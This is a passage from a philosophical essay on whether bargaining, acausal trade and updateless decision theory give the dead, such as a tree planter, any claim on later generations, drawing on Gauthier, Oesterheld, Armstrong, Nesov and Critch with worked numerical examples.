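So far, a party with nothing to offer has received nothing in its own right. David Gauthier, who tries to derive morality from bargaining, accepts a similar result for morality itself. He argues that rational people will limit how they pursue their own interests, in ways they would have agreed to in a fair bargain, because others will cooperate only with those who do. The bargainers know who they are and what advantages they have. Someone who can contribute nothing gives them no reason to limit themselves, and so is left out of the bargain.

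Under Gauthier's theory, nobody may improve their own position by making others worse off than they would have been without any contact. This rule applies even before any agreement, but it covers only people whose cooperation is wanted, so it does not help those who have nothing to contribute.

Carlsmith illustrates the problem with two men called Big and Little. Each can give himself one happy day or give the other man two happy days. Big can also get three happy days by burning Little alive. Big cares only about himself, so he burns Little, because cooperating would get him only two days. If Little could provide only 1.1 happy days, Big would burn him for 1.2. Carlsmith concludes that this kind of bargaining ties people's moral standing far too closely to their power and leaves animals, future people and some disabled people with little protection.

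He also thinks Gauthier's theory gives the wrong reasons for behaving well. Under the theory, beating up a homeless man for fun is a mistake because it conflicts with a bargain that would have benefited the attacker. The man's suffering matters only because it would have led him to insist on a term forbidding such attacks. By the same reasoning, an unconscious machine with enough to offer would have a stronger claim on us than a conscious being with nothing to offer.

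The dead are even weaker than Little, who could at least provide something, but it is less clear that they need the same protection. Burning Little would be terrible for him, whereas it is disputed whether felling the oaks would harm the planter at all. If felling them is wrong, the reason may be gratitude or respect, neither of which depends on her bargaining power.

One reply to Carlsmith's criticism is that bargaining can add to moral concern without replacing it. Gauthier does not object to people also caring about one another. Suppose the owner cares about the planter's utility a fifth as much as his own. Her 4 units from the hill are then worth 0.8 to him, less than the 1 unit he would give up by sparing the trees, so he fells them. If some form of cooperation gave her wishes a further weight of a tenth, her 4 units would be worth 1.2 to him, and he would spare the trees.

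This reply works for someone who wants to know what cooperation can contribute, but not for Gauthier's larger project, which was meant to give even a completely selfish person a reason to act morally. Carlsmith still sees a lot of value in honouring agreements that one would have made, but he would rather call this cooperation than morality. On that view, a weight of zero for the dead means only that they have no bargaining claim on us, and how much they matter is a separate question.

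### Whether it is safe to exclude the dead

Oesterheld warns against rules of exclusion, which is a reason to hesitate before leaving out even the powerless. If we exclude anyone who ever cooperates superrationally, we should expect those who reason as we do to exclude us too.

The effect of excluding a group depends on how we define it. A rule against helping anyone who cannot help *us* would be disastrous for most cooperators in a large universe, because nearly everyone who could serve their values is someone they cannot help in return. But a rule against helping anyone who can no longer help *anybody* would exclude none of the living except a few who are completely powerless, so at first sight the owner could adopt it and lose nothing.

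But he is going to die, and as on the honouring ladder, he should expect successors who reason as he does to treat him as he treated the dead. Excluding the dead is therefore much riskier than excluding people who never cooperate, since he will one day be dead himself. So Oesterheld's argument does cover the dead, as long as the decision-makers care about what happens after they die.

This argument covers the dead less well when someone's own position is secure. An owner who knows that nobody will come after him, or who cares only about his own lifetime, is as safe as a civilisation that knows it is the strongest. Unless they are updateless, such people risk nothing by excluding the dead, at least from their successors.

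Even people who expect to be powerless one day may not gain from a rule that includes the powerless. Suppose Ada takes part in many divisions like the one with Pia, and everybody reasons exactly as she does. If they always include the person who adds nothing, she gets 3.33 units every time. If they always exclude that person, she gets 5 when she contributes and nothing when she doesn't. The two rules give her the same average if she has nothing to contribute a third of the time. Exclusion in this case only moves units from one person to another, so Ada loses by it only if she would be excluded more than a third of the time.

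The argument is stronger when the weak gain more from being helped than the helpers give up. If the owner spares the hill, he loses 1 and the planter gains 4. Suppose people's decisions match perfectly, and each person is sometimes the one who can make such a sacrifice and sometimes the one who would benefit from it. A rule of making the sacrifice then benefits anyone who is on the receiving end in more than one case out of five. The case for including the dead is therefore strongest for wishes that require little to honour and meant a lot to the people who had them.

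The owner might try to keep his own place in the bargain with a narrower rule, such as one that excludes everyone who lived before people had written about superrationality. That would exclude the planter but not him, and it might look like a fair way to identify cooperators. But his successors will probably understand cooperation better than he does, and they could exclude him by the same reasoning, since he won't have heard the best arguments of their time.

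A rule that excludes people who did nothing for anyone else is much safer, because the owner can avoid being excluded by doing something for others. It would exclude a past landowner who felled all his trees and planted none, but not the planter. It would also stop people from claiming a share just because they once existed, as they could if everyone had a veto. Oesterheld's argument gives the owner a reason to give the planter some weight, but the rule does not settle how much.

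## Weights set before or after the parties know their place in time

The planter's weight depends a great deal on when we suppose the bargain takes place. In 1820 she could offer her heirs a forest, but today the owner already has the forest and she has nothing else to offer.

### One contribution, two results

Ada and Ben can still produce 10 units together and nothing separately. Suppose Pia, who used to add nothing, can now do work in advance that raises their joint output to 14. Her work is useless unless both Ada and Ben take part, so no other group can produce anything.

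If the three bargain before Pia starts, the Shapley value gives her 4/3. She adds 4 if she joins last, which happens in a third of the orders, and otherwise adds nothing. Ada and Ben get 19/3 each, or about 6.33. They split the original 10 equally because they can produce it without Pia, and all three split the extra 4 equally because producing it requires all of them.

Now suppose that Pia has finished her work and died before anyone bargains. Ada and Ben can produce 14 without her consent, so the Shapley value gives her 0 and them 7 each. Her share in the core also falls to 0. If they had bargained before she started, she could have got anything up to 4, because Ada and Ben could reject any split that left them less than 10 between them.

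Ada and Ben seem to do better by counting afterwards, but Pia may see this coming. If the work costs her 1 unit, she will do it for 4/3 but not for 0. If she expects 0, she stays at home, and Ada and Ben get 5 each instead of 6.33. The bequest has the same structure and the same limit. If Pia would have done the work anyway, Ada and Ben could have relied on 14 from the start, and even an early bargain would have given her nothing.

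### The remote-controlled cake maker

Oesterheld gives an example in which two people want to fix their weights before they know their situation. One likes strawberry cake twice as much as vanilla, and the other likes vanilla twice as much as strawberry. On day one neither has any cake. On day two each will receive two buttons that control a distant machine, which makes only one flavour. The first button sends some cake to the person who presses it, and the second sends the other person 20% more than that. Each can press only one button. They will learn the flavour when they get the buttons. They can't communicate, but they reason identically about cooperation.

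On day one their positions are symmetrical, so it seems reasonable to give their utilities equal weight. All the cake then goes to whoever prefers the flavour the machine makes. On day two they learn that it makes vanilla. Equal weights now give everything to the vanilla lover, and the strawberry lover does worse than she would without a deal. Oesterheld suggests that it would now be more natural to give her twice the weight, as variance normalisation would. With those weights, a slice of vanilla counts the same whoever eats it, so each person presses the button that sends the larger amount to the other.

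Suppose the flavours are equally likely and the first button sends one slice. The strawberry lover gets 1 unit of utility from a slice of vanilla and 2 from a slice of strawberry, so her results are as follows.

| When they set the weights | If vanilla | If strawberry | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never (no deal) | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Day two | 1.2 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| Day one | 0 | 4.4 | 2.2 |

The vanilla lover's averages are the same. So on day one, both would commit to equal weights, even though they know that one of them will end up with nothing. These weights are updateless because the parties keep to them whatever they learn later.

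Welfare economists similarly distinguish between people's preferences *ex ante*, before uncertainty is resolved, and *ex post*, after it is resolved (Mongin and Pivato 2018). The principle that society should respect unanimous preferences has an *ex ante* version and an *ex post* version. Both cake lovers prefer equal weights *ex ante*, but one of them doesn't *ex post*.

The Nash solution also depends on timing here. It selects the day-one plan if the parties bargain on day one and the day-two plan if they wait. Myerson (1981), in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, proved that any linear rule that never wastes gains must be utilitarian, meaning that it maximises a sum with fixed weights. A rule is linear, roughly, if choosing before the facts are known gives the same result on average as choosing afterwards. But maximising such a sum can leave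 somebody worse off than having no deal, as it does the strawberry lover. A rule that makes sure everybody gains, given what they know when they bargain, will therefore tend to give different results at different times.

The same reasoning applies to generations. Suppose two people know that one of them will be a planter and the other an heir, but not which. With the earlier figures for the bequest, they average 3 units if the heir spares the oaks (2 for the planter and 4 for the heir), but only 1.5 if he fells them (−2 and 5). Before learning their roles, both would agree that the heir should spare the oaks.

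This agreement doesn't require the planter to predict anything, so it would cover the grandmother who planted only out of love. But it would also cover a farmhand who planted nothing, if he had a wish that was worth 4 to him and took 1 from the living. People who don't know which role they will have want to protect everyone's most important wishes, not only those of benefactors.

Oesterheld doubts that learning more would shift the weights much between distant civilisations. A compromise that harms your values here may help them elsewhere, so you would need broad and reliable knowledge of the whole multiverse to discover that it was bad for them. If some information would shift the weights, he thinks cooperators should become updateless before they encounter it. This advice comes too late for the owner of the forest, who has always known that he lives after the planter. That fact alone removes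 her weight if they bargain now.

### Bargaining before anyone exists

The cake lovers existed on day one, but Armstrong's series of posts *Acausal trade* (2017) considers agreements that people would have made before any of them existed. One of the posts, *Full decision algorithms*, imagines "waiting souls", disembodied representatives of each possible utility function, who negotiate before the universe begins.

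It seems better for the souls to weight each utility function by the probability that its holder will exist than to weight them all equally. Under equal weights, a person who was almost certain never to exist would count as much as one who was certain to exist, but would suddenly count for nothing once the probability reached zero. If the owner was certain to exist and the planter had only an even chance, the planter's utility would count half as much as the owner's, which is still more than the quarter needed to save the oaks.

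Armstrong also describes a version that counts only people who actually exist at some point. It includes the dead on the same terms as the living and leaves out people who might have lived but never did. The owner is certain that the planter existed, so the planter's wishes would get their full weight, however unlikely her birth had once been.

In a third version, people look at who else is in the agreement and join only if they gain from it. The owner would decline because he already has the planter's forest.

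Armstrong rejects bargains made before anyone exists. He accepts that agents often have good reason to commit themselves before they learn something, because they can expect to benefit, but nobody can do this before being born. If a predictor told you that you had a 50% chance of being born with some radically different and stupid set of values, Armstrong thinks you would have no reason to serve those values. Simulations of the two possible people could have benefited from making a deal before either person existed, but the deal would never benefit the person who was actually born.

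Armstrong's argument is about merely possible people, whereas the planter lived and left a forest. But it still works against treating her as the owner's partner, because the owner could never have insured himself against being born early. He had already had the good luck to be born late by the time he existed.

Armstrong allows some exceptions. Agreeing may be in your interest if you are unsure whether you are the simulation, or if a large network of agents is committed to enforcing such agreements. And if worlds in which we never existed are real, and we care what happens in them, we can trade with their inhabitants in the usual way. This last exception does not remove the owner's earlier problem. The past is real and he may care how people fared in it, but in ordinary acausal trade he still already knows what his planter did.

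### The argument for early weights

The case for giving the planter the weight she would have had in an early bargain has three premises:

1. People who did not know when they would live would have agreed to give weight to those who came before them.
2. A person should keep to terms she would have accepted in that position, even after she learns when she lives.
3. That position is a fair place to start, and doesn't merely suit whoever proposes it.

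The first premise depends on how much the people know. If everyone knows that Pia has finished her work, she gets 0. If they bargain before she starts but know who is who, the Shapley value gives her 4/3. If none of the three knows which of them will be Pia, every division of the 14 units gives each of them the same amount on average. With diminishing returns, they would all prefer the safety of an equal division, which would give Pia 14/3, or about 4.67. "Before the bargain" can therefore mean two different positions, and Pia gets as much as the other two people only in the one where nobody knows who will be Pia.

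It also depends on the probabilities they use. Suppose that planters plant regardless of what their heirs do. Someone who agrees to spare the oaks loses 1 if she turns out to be an heir and gains 4 if she turns out to be a planter, so she should agree only if her chance of being an heir is below 80%. If planters plant only for the sake of the hill, she should agree whatever that chance is, because otherwise there would be no forest. The probability therefore matters only for planters whose generosity did not depend on a trade. There is no obvious way to choose it, and counting people, estates or years might each give a different figure.

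It is also unclear what else the owner should pretend not to know. If he used the beliefs of 1820, he would have to base his policy on many things he now knows to be false. He could instead ignore only his own date of birth and use everything else he has learned. That seems more sensible, but ignoring that one fact still needs a justification.

### Counterfactual mugging and the bargain nobody made

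The usual test of the second premise is the earlier coin game, in which a predictor asks for $100 if the coin lands tails and, if it lands heads, rewards players who would have paid. In Nesov's (2009) *Counterfactual Mugging*, the player first hears of the game after the coin has landed tails, so she had no chance to commit herself beforehand. She will never meet the predictor again, and even if there are many parallel worlds, the coin lands tails in nearly all of them, so paying now just costs her $100.

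One reader answered with another scenario. Suppose the predictor had told you that the coin landed heads, but that you won't get $10,000 because it predicted you would refuse to pay on tails. You would wish you were the sort of person who pays, and to be that sort of person, the reader argued, you had better pay when the time comes. A second reader objected that the two results are no longer equally likely, because the coin has already landed. The updateless reply is that a player following the policy sets that information aside. She knows how the coin landed, but she chooses what to do on tails as part of a plan that also covers heads.

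The forest fits this pattern if we treat being born late as the result of the toss. The owner knows that he is not the planter, just as the player knows that the coin landed tails. On the updateless view, he should choose what heirs do as part of a plan that also covers the possibility that he is a planter.

Armstrong thinks it is too late for the player to commit herself to paying unless she has thought about such games before. If she first considers the matter when the predictor tells her the result, she has been lucky and has no reason to undo her luck. He compares this with a game that depends on whether 17 × 19 is 323. The player may be unsure for a moment and could commit herself to paying then, but Armstrong thinks she would do better to work out the multiplication.

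Oesterheld replies that nobody needs to have thought about this particular game, because someone who had always reasoned correctly about decisions would already have adopted a general policy of doing what she would have committed herself to do. That policy covers even games she has never heard of. But most people have not always reasoned this way, and the owner certainly hadn't when he first saw the oaks. Oesterheld mentions justifications that don't rely on an earlier commitment, though he calls them more complicated and not well established.

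Intuitions about the game vary with how people describe it. According to LessWrong, a forum about rationality, Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks most people would pay if such a predictor were a regular part of life. One reader of Nesov's post offered a more ordinary case. A company is selling 100 tickets at $100 each for a prize of $10,000, and only two unscratched tickets are left. You are out, so your neighbour Bob buys one for you. It loses, and he asks for his $100 back. Another reader thought you should repay him, because the ticket was worth $5,000 when he bought it.

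Bob is like a past cooperator in that he takes a risk for somebody who never asked him to. But the readers noticed that you have other reasons to repay him. He is a friend, and you would like him to do the same again, whereas the owner cannot encourage the planter to plant more trees because she is dead. It is also unclear whether Bob would have given you the prize only if you were someone who would have repaid him for a losing ticket. Without these other reasons, the case becomes Nesov's game, and people are much less sure what to do.

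A symmetrical version of the game makes the updateless policy look better. The predictor asks for $100 however the coin lands, then pays $10,000 to anyone who would also have paid on the other result. People who would pay either way always gain $9,900, while people who never pay get nothing. A generation in the middle of the honouring ladder is in a similar position, but an evidential reasoner there may already have a reason to honour the dead. Updatelessness makes the greatest difference to a member of a known last generation, who faces something much more like the original game, in which she can only lose by paying.

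The choice of probabilities is a problem here too. A reader of *Counterfactual Mugging* invented a second predictor, No-mega, who gives $10,000 to people who would have refused to pay the first. If you know in advance that you will meet one or the other, then with Nesov's dollar amounts, paying is the better policy only if the chance of meeting No-mega is below about 33%. Some readers replied that No-mega can be ignored once the first predictor has appeared. Another objected that an updateless agent isn't supposed to use what she has learned in this way. Someone else answered that an updateless policy can still specify what to do on meeting a particular predictor, and that for every possible No-mega, there could just as well be a being who rewards the opposite policy.

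That reply works for imaginary predictors, because nobody has evidence for one over the other. But some real benefactors probably left more to heirs they expected to obey, and others to heirs they expected to think for themselves. An owner who sets his policy from an early standpoint has to estimate how common each kind was. If enough benefactors preferred independence, the early bargain would require him to ignore requests like the planter's, unless he could tell from the request which kind of benefactor had made it.

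### Choosing the starting point

The third premise matters because each party could choose a starting point that suits it and call that the natural one. Ada and Ben would prefer to bargain after Pia has done her work, because they then get 7 each. Pia would prefer to start before anyone knows which party they will be.

Oesterheld's objection to Dennis, who wanted everybody to cooperate except himself, also applies to the living. If the owner starts the bargain today because that leaves the planter with nothing, his successors can start theirs after he is dead. Whatever he leaves them will then already be theirs, so he will have nothing to offer. Under a rule of always counting from the present, no generation gets any return on its gifts. Anyone who wants something from later people therefore has a strong reason to reject the rule, but this doesn't show which earlier moment to choose.

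Earlier people could also abuse the choice. *Preemption or Wait and See?* considers two people who have to share a surplus of uncertain size. Each can commit to a demand before learning the size or wait until they know it. The paper finds that if the uncertainty is small enough, committing early is better whatever the other person does. But early demands may exceed the surplus, and then the negotiations break down.

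Past generations were able to make their demands first. Suppose each owner of an estate asks his successors never to touch a particular fifth of it, and each chooses a different fifth. Each request might look modest to the owner who makes it, but after five owners the sixth has no land left to use. People who did not know when they would live might turn out to be the first owner or the sixth, so they would want to limit such requests, perhaps by letting them lapse after a certain time. The rule against perpetuities, to which Hanson objects, has a similar effect. Setting the weights before people know their place in time can therefore favour the living as well as the dead.

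### Power held then and power held now

An early bargain must also specify each party's power. The planter's leverage was 2.5 in 1820 but is zero today, so Finnveden's condition rules out any deal with her.

If we base weights on the power people held when they were alive, our ancestors can claim far more than the planter does. They decided what institutions and knowledge to leave us, and whether to have children at all. If Ada and Ben would never have been born without Pia, all three are necessary to produce anything, and the Shapley value gives each a third of the 14 units.

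The trouble is that so many ancestors were necessary. A person has 2,046 ancestors in the previous ten generations if none appears twice in the family tree. If her existence depended on all of them, and we treat them all as parties to an early bargain, she keeps 1/2,047 of whatever she produces. Her disagreement payoff is also unclear, since without a deal she would not have existed to receive it.

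We can avoid this result by asking how the ancestors would have used their power without a bargain. Most people who had children would have had them regardless of what they expected their distant descendants to do. They had enormous power over us, but they did not use it in return for anything. As with the bequest, only what they would have withheld without a bargain can count as their side of a trade.

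### Shared norms and ancestors with norms we reject

Andrew Critch proposes focusing less on what one party gives another and more on norms that a great many parties could accept, an approach he calls acausal normalcy. Acausal trade is usually described as two civilisations simulating each other and agreeing on an exchange. Critch argues that this is inefficient, because reasoning about each other takes fewer resources than running simulations, and because producing something that many others value is better than bargaining with one partner at a time. He also thinks civilisations can work out norms that nearly all of them would endorse, and that human moral philosophers have been doing roughly this for a long time.

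Critch thinks the most likely norms are about respecting boundaries, such as a person's skin, a fence around a garden or a national border, and getting consent before crossing them. A rule against entering someone's home without permission is a likelier norm than a rule about keeping up with fashion. He does not claim that people follow such norms automatically, and humans often don't.

When a reader asked why civilisations would not merge their utility functions instead, Critch answered that they would first have to agree how. They could multiply their gains, as in the Nash solution, or add their utilities, as Harsanyi did, and they would need protection against anyone who exaggerated their preferences to get a larger share. He thinks they need some norms before they can agree on weights.

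This approach would help the planter if people of most periods would accept a norm of respecting modest last wishes. The owner would not need to work out what the planter in particular gave or predicted. But a norm about consent does not apply easily to the dead. If the hill still counts as the planter's, nobody can ever get permission to fell the oaks, even if they become diseased. People who might live at any time would probably want such a boundary to expire, or want a living person to have the authority to consent.

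One reader of Critch's proposal was inclined to give more weight to the norms of more powerful beings, though somewhat less than in proportion to their power. The reader counted our ancestors among the powerful because they once had so much power over our existence. This raised a problem, because ancestors often had norms that we reject. For example, if they valued monogamy only because it limited disease, we can serve the same purpose with tests and vaccines. But the reader thought that if they valued it for its own sake, we might have to weigh the interests of powerful people in the past against those of "less powerful people today".

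Suppose a village once had 100 elders, each of whom would gain 0.1 units of utility if later villagers followed a strict marriage rule. Each of the 20 villagers alive today would lose 1 unit by following it. With equal weights, the elders gain 10 units in total and the villagers lose 20, so the villagers should ignore the rule. If the elders' former power triples their weight, their gain counts as 30 and the villagers should follow the rule.

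It is doubtful that the elders' power should count in this way. They would very probably have raised their children even if they had expected the rule to lapse, in which case they gave up nothing for it. People who did not know whether they would be elders or later villagers would also have rejected the rule, because it does more harm than good overall.

The two ways of setting weights early therefore conflict. If we count the power each person held in the past, a landowner gets more weight than a farmhand, and both may get more than someone who is powerless today. If nobody knows who they will be, past power adds no weight, so the farmhand and the powerless villager have the same protection as the landowner. The planter's request could succeed under either approach, since sparing the hill burdens the owner little and mattered a lot to the planter. If she had also demanded that every heir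 marry within her church, that demand would fail under the second approach and might succeed under the first, but only if she would have planted fewer trees without it.
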